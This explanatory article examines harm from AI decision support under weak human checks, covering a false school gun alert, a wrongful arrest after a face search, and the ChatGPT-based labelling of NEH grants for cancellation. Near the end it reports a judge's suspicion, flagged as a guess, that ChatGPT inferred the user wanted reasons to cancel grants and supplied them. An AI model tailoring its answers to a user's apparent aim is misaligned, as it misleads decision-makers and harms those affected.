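# AI decision support without adequate human control: how a working model causes harm and how human checks are designed and tested

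## When a working model is not enough

Decision support is software whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. The output may be a score, a ranking, an alert, a forecast or a recommendation. For example, a judge may read a program's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend before passing sentence, or a radiologist may examine a scan on which software has marked a suspicious region. Such a tool can do serious harm even when it performs as its makers say and nobody attacks it.

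On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert, software that searches school security camera images for guns, sent an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. Three safety officials reviewed it and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal reported the same alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. The student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found a bag of chips. Spokespeople for the company and the school district said the technology had worked as intended.

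That reply is easier to defend than it sounds, because Omnilert picks out images that resemble a gun and leaves the judgment to people, and the reviewers judged correctly within two minutes. Their cancellation did not reach the principal in time. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, enlarged the video, and noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. The inspector general also found no bias in the software's detection, though Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part.

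### Purpose, misuse and control points

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the EU AI Act's definitions, covers most of the terms used below. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Omnilert's maker is a provider and the school system is a deployer. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so claims in a brochure count as well as those in the manual.

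Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage in the same law, uses the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a caseworker with forty files to get through in one afternoon might treat a ranking meant to set the order of work as a verdict on each file. This is misuse even though the caseworker means no harm.

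Article 3 also defines the performance of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A performance figure is therefore evidence only about that purpose, and a claim that a model works is incomplete unless it names the purpose.

A control point is a step at which a named person can examine, change, stop or reverse what follows from an AI output. That person is the reviewer. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the output, and it may be right or wrong. At Kenwood, the three officials were the reviewers at a control point on the official route from the software to the police, but there was no reviewer on the other route, from the principal's phone to the precinct.

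### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

Providers and deployers often describe a human check as a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the phrase conveys almost nothing about what the person can see, when they can step in or whether stepping in has any effect. They point out that it combines two meanings. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means passing on information, normally without expecting action, whereas a person in a control loop sends back instructions that change what happens. Baltimore County sent its principals Omnilert notifications "for awareness purposes", which is the first meaning, but the principal acted as though part of a control loop.

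Wilson and colleagues would stop using the metaphor for decision systems. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) keep the vocabulary but define its terms more strictly, by what happens if the person does nothing.

A person is an approver if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate, and a compulsory signature counts as one even when it has become routine. The judge with the risk score is an approver, and most users of decision support are formally approvers too.

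If the output takes effect unless a person intervenes, that person is a monitor, whom Baum and Laux compare to a switch. A monitor watches a process that runs by itself and can prevent, modify or override its result. Approvers and monitors have clearly different roles, even when their screens look alike. An approver must accept a suggestion before the system carries it out, whereas a monitor might have thirty seconds to veto it. If the monitor is out of the room during that time, the suggestion takes effect.

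Someone who reviews results afterwards, from logs or audits, can change only future decisions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a mild example, in which tutors read students' past conversations with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers. This feedback comes too late to help the student who received a bad answer. But when an office holds back a batch of decisions until someone has checked it, Baum and Laux class the checker as a monitor, because the checker can still change a decision before it takes effect.

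Each role has a typical weakness, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Approvers start rubber-stamping when the volume is high, monitors become less vigilant over time, and reviewers of aggregate results find harm to an individual late. The usual remedy is to combine the roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong output for one patient, safety officers watch for a gradual loss of accuracy, and a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients.

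A person who must approve every case is not necessarily a safeguard. If they click "approve" without judging any of the cases, they meet Baum and Laux's definition of a gate but not their definition of an overseer, which requires preparation and a real ability to reduce risk. Baum and Laux also see a conflict in giving one person both jobs, because someone who keeps the process running has less distance from it.

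### Three sources of harm

Even when a model performs to specification and nobody attacks it, it can cause harm if people use it outside its intended purpose, if its errors are too serious for the decision it supports, or if the human check on its output is ineffective.

When a model is used outside its intended purpose, its published performance figure no longer applies to the decision being made. A score built to select files for closer review may do that well and still be unfit as grounds for closing a file. A new manager or deadline can lead to this kind of misuse even if the software stays the same.

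Errors can cause serious harm even when everyone uses the tool as the provider intended. Any system that sorts uncertain cases will misclassify some, and a careful provider publishes how many. Whether that number is tolerable depends on the consequences of a mistake. The same model with the same settings may produce one false alarm that leads to a phone call and another that brings armed police.

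An ineffective human check is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the safeguard exists on paper. Gaube and colleagues break a working check into conditions that can each fail separately. The reviewer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer also needs the authority and skill to act, and a useful action must be available at that moment. When an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means of doing so, Gaube and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of human control.

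The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes a case in which advisers lacked authority over an algorithm. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, however well its members understood the problem.

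Even a reviewer with full authority may not use it. The most studied reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A reviewer may trust the software's apparent expertise, feel unqualified to question it, or fear the consequences of overriding an output that later proves right. The EDPS observes that such a decision is in effect automated, and cites the term "quasi-automation" for it. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. That alone does not prove automation bias, since an officer who read the whole file and agreed with the score would leave the same record. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what reviewers do when the output is wrong, which researchers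 test in experiments.

### Base rates and false flags

How often a flag is wrong depends only partly on the model. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 cases for something present in 1% of them (the base rate). It flags 95% of the true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the other cases unflagged (its specificity).

| | Present | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
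| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The provider can truthfully advertise a tool that is right 95% of the time. Yet of the 590 flagged cases only 95 are true ones, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is about 16%. Five flags in six are wrong. The reason is that 5% of a very large group outnumbers 95% of a very small one. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide here in any case: a rule that never flagged anybody would be right 99% of the time.) In general:

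positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the same tool, the positive predictive value rises to 68% at a base rate of 10% and falls below 2% at a base rate of 0.1%. The provider would have to raise specificity from 95% to about 99.9%, with sensitivity unchanged, to reach a positive predictive value of 90% at the original base rate of 1%. The school alerts look like a similar low-base-rate problem. Omnilert had sent Baltimore County's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of them warranted contacting the police.

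The same effect applies to probability scores. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves how a correct probability must change when a model moves to a population with a different base rate, provided that true cases look the same in both populations and so do the other cases. If odds are the probability of a thing divided by the probability of its absence, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old base-rate odds. Suppose a tool calibrated where the base rate is 10% gives a score of 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. Where the base rate is 1%, the odds become 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. The screen still shows 50%, so a deployer who reads the score as an even chance overestimates the probability by a factor of six. Using a tool outside its intended purpose often causes harm in this way, because tools that providers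 develop on people already under suspicion, or already ill, are easy to apply to everyone else.

### What remains after the reviewer

If a reviewer checks each flag before anyone acts on it, they might reject 60% of the false flags and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. They would then reject 297 of the 495 false flags, leaving 198. They would also reject about five of the 95 true flags, so missed cases would rise from 5 to about 10.

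This reviewer is good by most standards. Total errors fall from 500 to about 208, and the reviewer overrides roughly half of all flags, so is clearly not rubber-stamping them. But 198 of the 288 or so cases the organisation now acts on are wrongly flagged, and the positive predictive value has risen only to 31%. To raise it to 90%, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of the false flags instead of 60%.

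The residual error is the error that remains after review, including mistakes the reviewer added. It depends on both the model and the reviewer, so neither one's score is enough to measure it. An organisation also cannot assume that the 60% from one context will hold in another. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people's success in rejecting false face matches varied with the algorithm and its settings.

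A reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot correct the errors that the tool missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows the effect in a simulation of checks on payments in the main US food-aid programme. It assumed as standard that the AI system flags 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of the real errors flagged. When either rate dropped to 60% and the other stayed at 80%, reviewing the AI's flags alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target. The number was the same because staff corrected 48% of detectable errors in both cases.

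Adding ordinary review of the unflagged cases raised those numbers to 25 and 24. Ordinary review can catch errors that the AI system missed, but flagged cases get no second review in the simulated design, so any error that a reviewer sees and fails to correct in them remains.

### When an error margin is too wide

Whether 198 wrongful actions are too many depends on what each one costs compared with a missed case. Let p be the probability that a case is a true one. Write C_FP for the cost of acting wrongly (a false positive) and C_FN for the cost of wrongly not acting (a false negative), and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since the action is wrong whenever the case is not a true one. Not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice only when

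p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is the two-cost form of a rule in Elkan's paper. The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability above which one should act. Costs can include things other than money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. The threshold can also be far from one half. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate if fraud would cost it enough.

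Doctors use the same reasoning in reverse, inferring from the threshold how bad one error is relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* uses a threshold of 10% as its illustration, at which a false positive weighs one-ninth as much as a true positive. If acting wrongly were instead nine times as bad as failing to act, the probability would have to exceed 90% to justify acting.

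The table shows the invented tool used for three decisions. It counts each milder error as 1 and gives the weighted total of errors over the same 10,000 cases.

| Which error is worse | Threshold | Act on nobody | Act on every flag | Act on flags the reviewer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a case, nine times | 10% | 900 | 540 | 286 |
| Missing a case, four times | 20% | 400 | 515 | 237 |
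| Acting wrongly, nine times | 90% | 100 | 4,460 | 1,792 |

The model, reviewer and error rates are the same in all three rows. At a 10% threshold, the tool is worth using even without the reviewer, because a flagged case has a 16% chance of being a true one. At 20%, the tool does more harm than good on its own but is useful with the reviewer, who raises that chance to 31%. At 90%, the reviewer removes more than half of the harm, but the organisation would still do far better to switch the tool off.

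Review can also make matters worse. This reviewer removes 297 false flags but causes nearly five extra missed cases, so review is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than about 63 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, the organisation should act on every flag or find a reviewer who dismisses fewer true ones.

None of this determines how bad each kind of error is. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the scale of thresholds "preference", which makes clear that the threshold depends on how someone weighs the harms. The man considering a biopsy would bear both harms himself. But when a deployer sets the threshold, a false flag usually harms someone else, so a deployer that counts only its own expenses will set the threshold too low.

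The deployer partly controls how much harm errors do, however, because the harm depends on what happens after a flag. The checklist for human intervention in EDPS (2026) recommends stricter and more fail-safe checks where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter ones where it is low. A deployer can also lower the risk. Charles County, another Maryland school district that uses Omnilert, sends its alerts only to the security team, whose members review them before anyone involves the police. The district's safety director told The Baltimore Banner that in most cases he can send the principal a picture, ask who the student is, and call the parents if the gun turns out to be a toy.

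## The arrest of Robert Dillon after a face search

On 26 August 2024 a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a self-employed crab fisherman, at his home in Fort Myers, Florida. Dillon was charged with trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, where he says he had never been. Prosecutors dropped the case 59 days later. Police had found his name through a face search, in which software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs.

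Dillon is suing the police. The fullest account of the case is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, filed on his behalf on 13 July 2026. It gives only his side. Some of its claims quote police records, while others are made "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but cannot yet prove.

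### How a face search works

An operator starts with a probe image, a picture of the person the police want to identify. The software finds the face, may resize or enhance it, and converts it into a template, a numerical code for the face's features. It compares this template with the stored template of every photograph in the database and scores each pair for similarity. It then lists the candidates, normally with the highest score first. Depending on the settings, the list may contain hundreds of faces, and the right one may be far down.

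Many Florida police forces use a system called FACES, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs. According to the ACLU, it held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driver's licence photographs, and at least 196 agencies had access. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that 263 police departments were using it by mid-2022 and that its algorithms come from the company Idemia.

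Such a system works in the limited sense that a good algorithm will usually put the right person at or near the top of the list if the database contains that person and the probe image is clear. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests how well competing algorithms do this. Biometric Update notes that most of them have shown bias in NIST's tests, but the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between demographic groups.

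If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. The software still returns the strangers who look most like the culprit, unless the operator has set a minimum score and no photograph reaches it. The list itself does not show that the culprit is missing from the database.

The accuracy of a face search depends heavily on image quality. Database photographs usually show a person facing the camera in good light, but a probe image from a security camera may be blurred, dark or taken from above. According to guidance from a US forensic standards body, quoted by the ACLU, current systems work best with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and the lower end is enough only in ideal conditions. Accuracy measured on clear photographs therefore does not apply to a search that starts from a poor one. An operator also cannot rely on human judgment to make up for the lost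 accuracy, since the complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners on simulated search tasks.

### Why a 93% match is not a 93% probability

The police records in Dillon's case describe the search result as a "93% match". A similarity score measures how close two templates are, on a scale the software's designers chose. Some systems use percentages and others use a number from 0 to 1,000.

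Suppose a search returns three different people with scores of 93%, 92% and 91%. At most one of them can be the culprit, so their probabilities of being the culprit cannot add up to more than 100%. The scores add up to 276%, so they cannot be those probabilities.

The size of the database also affects how likely a high-scoring candidate is to be the wrong person. Suppose, again for illustration, that only one in a million comparisons between different people scores 93% or more. That would be a low error rate for unlocking a phone, where the software compares one face with one owner. But a search through 38.5 million images, if each showed a different person, would produce about 38 wrong candidates at that score or above. If the culprit were among them as well, a candidate picked at random would have about a 1 in 40 chance of being the right person. If the culprit were not in the database,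 the chance would be zero, even with the same 93% score.

To turn the score into a probability that the match is correct, an investigator would need to know how often two pictures of the same person score that high, how often pictures of two different people do, and how likely it is that the culprit is in the database. The first two figures would have to come from images as poor as the probe image. Even without these figures, the other candidates' scores would help. A candidate at 93% is a much better lead if nobody else is above 60% than if twenty others are at 92%.

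### From the search to the warrant

Late on 2 November 2023, a man at the Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer went to see the surveillance footage and attached two cellphone photographs to his report. The ACLU believes that these showed a computer screen playing the video, and that police used them for the search. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

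The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, circulated images of the suspect to nearby agencies. James Walters, a sergeant at one of them, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, replied by email on 15 December. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". The amended complaint does not identify the program that Walters used. It alleges that Walters did not warn that the result was only a lead, or mention the poor quality of the image or the number and scores of the other candidates. It also alleges that there is no sign that O'Connell asked about these things.

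O'Connell called Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon recalls O'Connell saying that he had the mugshot and the video in front of him and was convinced. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, only passed the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, O'Connell never recorded the call in the investigation file.

On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant's manager a photo array, made up of Dillon's photograph and five "fillers", which are pictures of people known to be innocent. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The manager wrote that she was 100% sure the man was Dillon. She had been busy that night and had not seen or heard the whole encounter, but she had told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer.

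O'Connell also asked for licence-plate camera data on Dillon's two vehicles. The cameras had not recorded either one in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. The case file then has no entries from 19 January until 31 July, when O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant. A judge signed it the next day.

The application reported the 93% match and the manager's choice of photograph. The ACLU alleges that it left out the plate search, Dillon's denial and scar, the poor quality of the image, and the fact that the suspect was a regular at a restaurant more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. The plate result is weak evidence, because cameras do not cover every road and a suspect can travel in somebody else's car. The manager's remark that the man was a regular customer is much stronger. Her identification was useful mainly because she had seen him several times before,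 and if she had, he was very unlikely to live five hours away. If the complaint is right, the application left out the best reason to doubt her choice.

When Dillon and his wife protested at the door, the arresting deputy answered that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Biometric Update, citing Gulf Coast News, reports that prosecutors cleared him after he sent them text messages indicating he had worked as usual on the day of the crime. O'Connell could have asked for such messages during the first phone call.

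### Who was supposed to check

The Jacksonville Beach police department's written policy on face searches, in force since April 2022, described results from FACES as "strictly investigative leads". It required officers to act on "the agency's own identity determination", not solely on the search. This states the intended purpose correctly under the EU definitions. But according to the ACLU, the policy did not specify how officers should make that determination. It set no standard for image quality, listed no evidence that would count as corroboration, and did not require a supervisor to review a warrant application that relied on a search.

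Each organisation involved has pointed to somebody else. Jacksonville Beach police have said only that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to proceed. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered him a face search hit as probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest. Both agencies told ABC News they could not comment on the lawsuit (Hipos and Yu, 2026, *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful*).

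In a statement to ABC News, the Pinellas sheriff's office called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false". It said its training makes clear that the technology is only an investigative tool, that results "are never 'matches'", and that an officer must establish probable cause independently. It also said that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause solely from a photo in the search results, and that any officer who did so is liable. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* adds that Pinellas called the failure "a people problem" and had an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach to send its officers for training before they used the system.

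This defence has considerable merit. If the allegations are true, no software made O'Connell leave the denial out of the file or the 300 miles out of the application, and an officer who withholds evidence can defeat almost any policy. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) links a series of such arrests to both faulty use of face recognition and a lack of investigative rigour.

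But O'Connell also obtained an identification from a witness before he applied for the warrant, so he could plausibly have believed that he had followed the policy. A rule against acting on a search result alone does not stop an officer who adds one more piece of evidence, even if that evidence is weak.

Low-quality images are also partly a design problem. A critic quoted in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) objects to the lack of technical safeguards against submitting them. Software could refuse an image with too few pixels between the eyes, or add a warning that the operator cannot remove from the result, so that the safeguard would not depend on a sergeant remembering his training.

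The judge was the last reviewer before the arrest and had full authority to refuse the warrant. But a judge who reads only the officer's account cannot weigh evidence the officer left out. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky case with the same problem. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in 2024 after a face search wrongly linked him to check fraud. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective, who denies wrongdoing. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. That police department also had a policy of treating face search results only as leads.

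Meredith also wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling only allows the suit to continue and does not bind a court in Florida. Even if a Florida court adopted the principle, the defendants in Dillon's case could argue that the manager had corroborated the search. That argument would depend largely on whether her choice was really separate evidence.

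Dillon's own suit is at an early stage. The original June version of the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The July version drops him and keeps the city, O'Connell, Walters and the Jacksonville sheriff. The ACLU of Florida's case page, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), last updated on 11 June, lists the status as "Filed".

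### When a witness repeats the algorithm's mistake

Two pieces of evidence support each other well when they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. A face search picks people because they look like the culprit. Any innocent person it picks will therefore be a lookalike, and a witness who compares faces with a memory of the culprit is likely to make the same mistake.

The usual way of building a photo array makes this worse. Officers choose fillers who resemble the person they suspect. If that person is only a lookalike, the fillers will tend to resemble the culprit less than he does. The ACLU argues that Dillon was almost by definition the closest match to the culprit among the six. The procedure may have added to the risk, because the officer showed the pictures one at a time and then all six together. Showing them together lets a witness choose the best likeness instead of comparing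 each face with her memory. The warrant application described the array as "sequential".

The strength of an identification depends on how much more likely the witness is to choose the suspect if he is guilty than if he is innocent:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds of guilt before × (chance of being chosen if guilty / chance of being chosen if innocent)

Suppose an officer starts with a 20% probability that the suspect is guilty (odds of 1 to 4), and that a witness would choose the real culprit 60% of the time. (All these figures are invented.) If the suspect's name came from a tip that had nothing to do with his face, the witness might choose him only 10% of the time if he were innocent. The identification then multiplies the odds by 6, and the probability of guilt rises to 60%. If the name came from a face search, an innocent suspect would look like the culprit, and the witness might choose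 him 50% of the time. The identification then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the probability rises to 23%.

An officer who treats the second kind of identification as the first will think the case is much stronger than it is. The manager's certainty does not help, because a close enough lookalike can make an honest witness completely sure. Having more people compare the faces also helps little. Two separate human checks, which EU law requires for some biometric identifications, can both fail if the reviewers see the same poor image and the same lookalike.

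Better fillers would reduce the problem, because if all six people resembled the man in the footage equally well, the witness would be no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than anyone else. Evidence that does not depend on appearance would be safer. The ACLU believes that the man in the footage ordered his food online or through an app, since he did not order at the counter, and that police never asked McDonald's for the records. The records might have led to a payment card or a phone number. Phone location data could have shown where Dillon was that night. Older footage of the regular customer would still have depended on appearance, but it might have provided a much better image.

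### What the known wrongful arrests can show

The ACLU counts 15 publicly known cases in the United States in which police wrongly arrested someone after relying on an incorrect face search. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo array. In others, an officer confirmed the likeness by eye. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey, although he had been miles from the crime and had an alibi police could have verified. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps of Tennessee at gunpoint for a case in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

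Two other cases involve the sheriff's office that ran the search on Dillon. In 2015 its analyst sent detectives the photo and criminal history of Willie Allen Lynch as the likely culprit in a fifty-dollar crack cocaine deal, although the algorithm had given the result a low score. The analyst later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives conceded that they had not received photos of the other candidates. Lynch maintained that the match was false. In March 2026, according to the ACLU, the office had Jalil Richardson arrested for a car theft committed while he was at work 400 miles away. The evidence was an "85% match" and a photo array. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

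The count of 15 is almost certainly too low. The complaint does not name Osorio, who was arrested in 2024. Cases can also take years to surface. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, and the press first reported it in April 2026. People who plead guilty to crimes they did not commit, or who never learn that police used a face search, may not appear in any count.

The count of fifteen wrongful arrests doesn't give an error rate, because nobody has a national total of searches or of the arrests that followed them. Fifteen would be alarming out of a thousand, but out of a million it would suggest that police usually catch the mistakes. Correct identifications rarely make the news. In an earlier search, a Lee County deputy identified Dillon as a suspect in a bar altercation in April 2023, and the complaint does not say whether that result was right.

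The ACLU also argues that the investigations in all the known cases followed materially the same pattern. The cases are good evidence of how the failure happens, but because they are all failures, they cannot show how often the same pattern leads to the right person. Measuring that would require a sample of all arrests that followed a face search and a photo array, including those that ended in a sound conviction. The cases do show that a search and a mistaken witness can together put an innocent person in jail, and that this has happened in several states under policies that described the results as leads. The press had reported at least six such arrests by the time O'Connell applied for his warrant, so the misuse was foreseeable.

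Biometric Update reports that most of the known wrongful arrests have been of Black people, and that the ACLU attributes this to bias in the algorithms. Dillon, however, is white. An algorithm that was equally accurate for every group would remove one source of unfairness, but it would still return lookalikes when the culprit is not in the database.

### Detroit's rule

Detroit police made three of the known wrongful arrests: Michael Oliver in 2019, Robert Williams in 2020 and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. In each case an incorrect search result led to a photo lineup, and the witness chose the wrong person. The city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its rules now prohibit an arrest based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup. The ACLU reports that Indiana has the same prohibition.

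Detroit's rule is more precise than saying that results are only leads, because it names the second step that officers had been treating as corroboration. Under that rule, the 93% match and the manager's choice would not together have justified arresting Dillon. O'Connell would have needed other evidence, and most of the obvious sources, such as the order records or Dillon's phone, might have cleared him. A supervisor or prosecutor can apply the rule without knowing anything about templates or scores, by asking what evidence remains without the search and the lineup.

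It is harder to tell whether the rule has prevented wrongful arrests. The complaint lists none by Detroit police after Woodruff's in February 2023, but that gap began more than a year before the settlement, and some other cases on the list took more than three years to become public.

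## How a chatbot was used to cancel humanities grants

Face-search software has a defined job, and NIST tests how well competing products do it. ChatGPT, by contrast, is OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, which generates text in response to whatever a user types. In March 2025 a US government employee used it to label research grants as related or unrelated to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In early April the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total.

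The fullest account is Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 7 May 2026 McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for the scholarly associations, writers and academics who had sued. She decided the case without a trial, relying on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. Her account is therefore better established than the complaint in Dillon's case, though the government has appealed.

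### The normal route to a grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that Congress created in 1965 to support work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Normally, a panel of peer reviewers assesses each application and the agency's staff make a recommendation. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the agency's chair and 26 private citizens, then advises the chair, who decides. With narrow exceptions, the law forbids the chair to approve or reject an application before hearing from the Council.

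Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs accept the Council's advice more than 90% of the time. Several groups of people have already examined an application before the chair decides, so frequent agreement does not necessarily mean the chair is rubber-stamping.

The agency rarely cancelled grants. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in his roughly two decades there, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants. The law does not require the chair to consult the Council about a cancellation, but it makes the consequences of a failed project depend on the chair's findings about that particular grantee.

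### Staff ratings, keywords and a prompt

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, DEI and "environmental justice" grants and federal funding of what he called "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable) for its connection to these subjects. The review did not itself cancel any grants, but Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, testified that its purpose was to identify grants for possible cancellation.

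On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) met the agency's leaders. The president had created DOGE to cut spending, and its formal role was to advise agencies. Neither man had experience in government or in managing grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of "Detection Codes", which included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

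Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated N/A, looking for more to cancel. He entered short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet into ChatGPT with a standard prompt that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, quotes a further instruction not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". The spreadsheet of prompts and answers has more than 1,100 rows.

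Fox copied the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff ratings to make the final lists. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation. DOGE kept only about 40 grants from the Biden years, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

### Why the answers were not classifications

Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The term could mean a staff training programme, any research about a minority group, or any project whose description contains the word "inclusive". Until somebody chooses a meaning, nobody can check whether ChatGPT's yes or no is correct. Fox and McDonald themselves disagreed about a grant for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after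 the Civil War. Fox testified that the documentary was DEI because it focused on a single race, while McDonald testified that it was not.

The words "relate at all" made the problem worse by setting the threshold close to zero, since almost any humanities project has some connection with culture, identity or public access. Such a low threshold might be acceptable if a flag only sent a file to an expert for a second look, but here a "Yes" could end a grant. Several grantees say they had given up a year's teaching or other work because their grants required it.

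The prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation. A chatbot writes its reply from beginning to end, so unless the version Fox used worked through the question first, the explanation could only justify a "Yes" or "No" that it had already given. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. That is a guess, and the wording of the prompt alone could explain many of the strange answers.

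Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications, the staff's earlier assessments or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh testified that he thought the spreadsheet descriptions were thorough. But a short description may leave out a project's methods and argument, which a chatbot cannot recover from the description alone.

One of the court's examples is "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT's output was "Yes", then a sentence about the industry's influence on local officials, waste management and infrastructure codes, then "#DEI". The sentence is a fair summary of the project, but it contains nothing about diversity, equity or inclusion. Because it is fluent and accurate, someone skimming the column could easily mistake it for a reason for the label.

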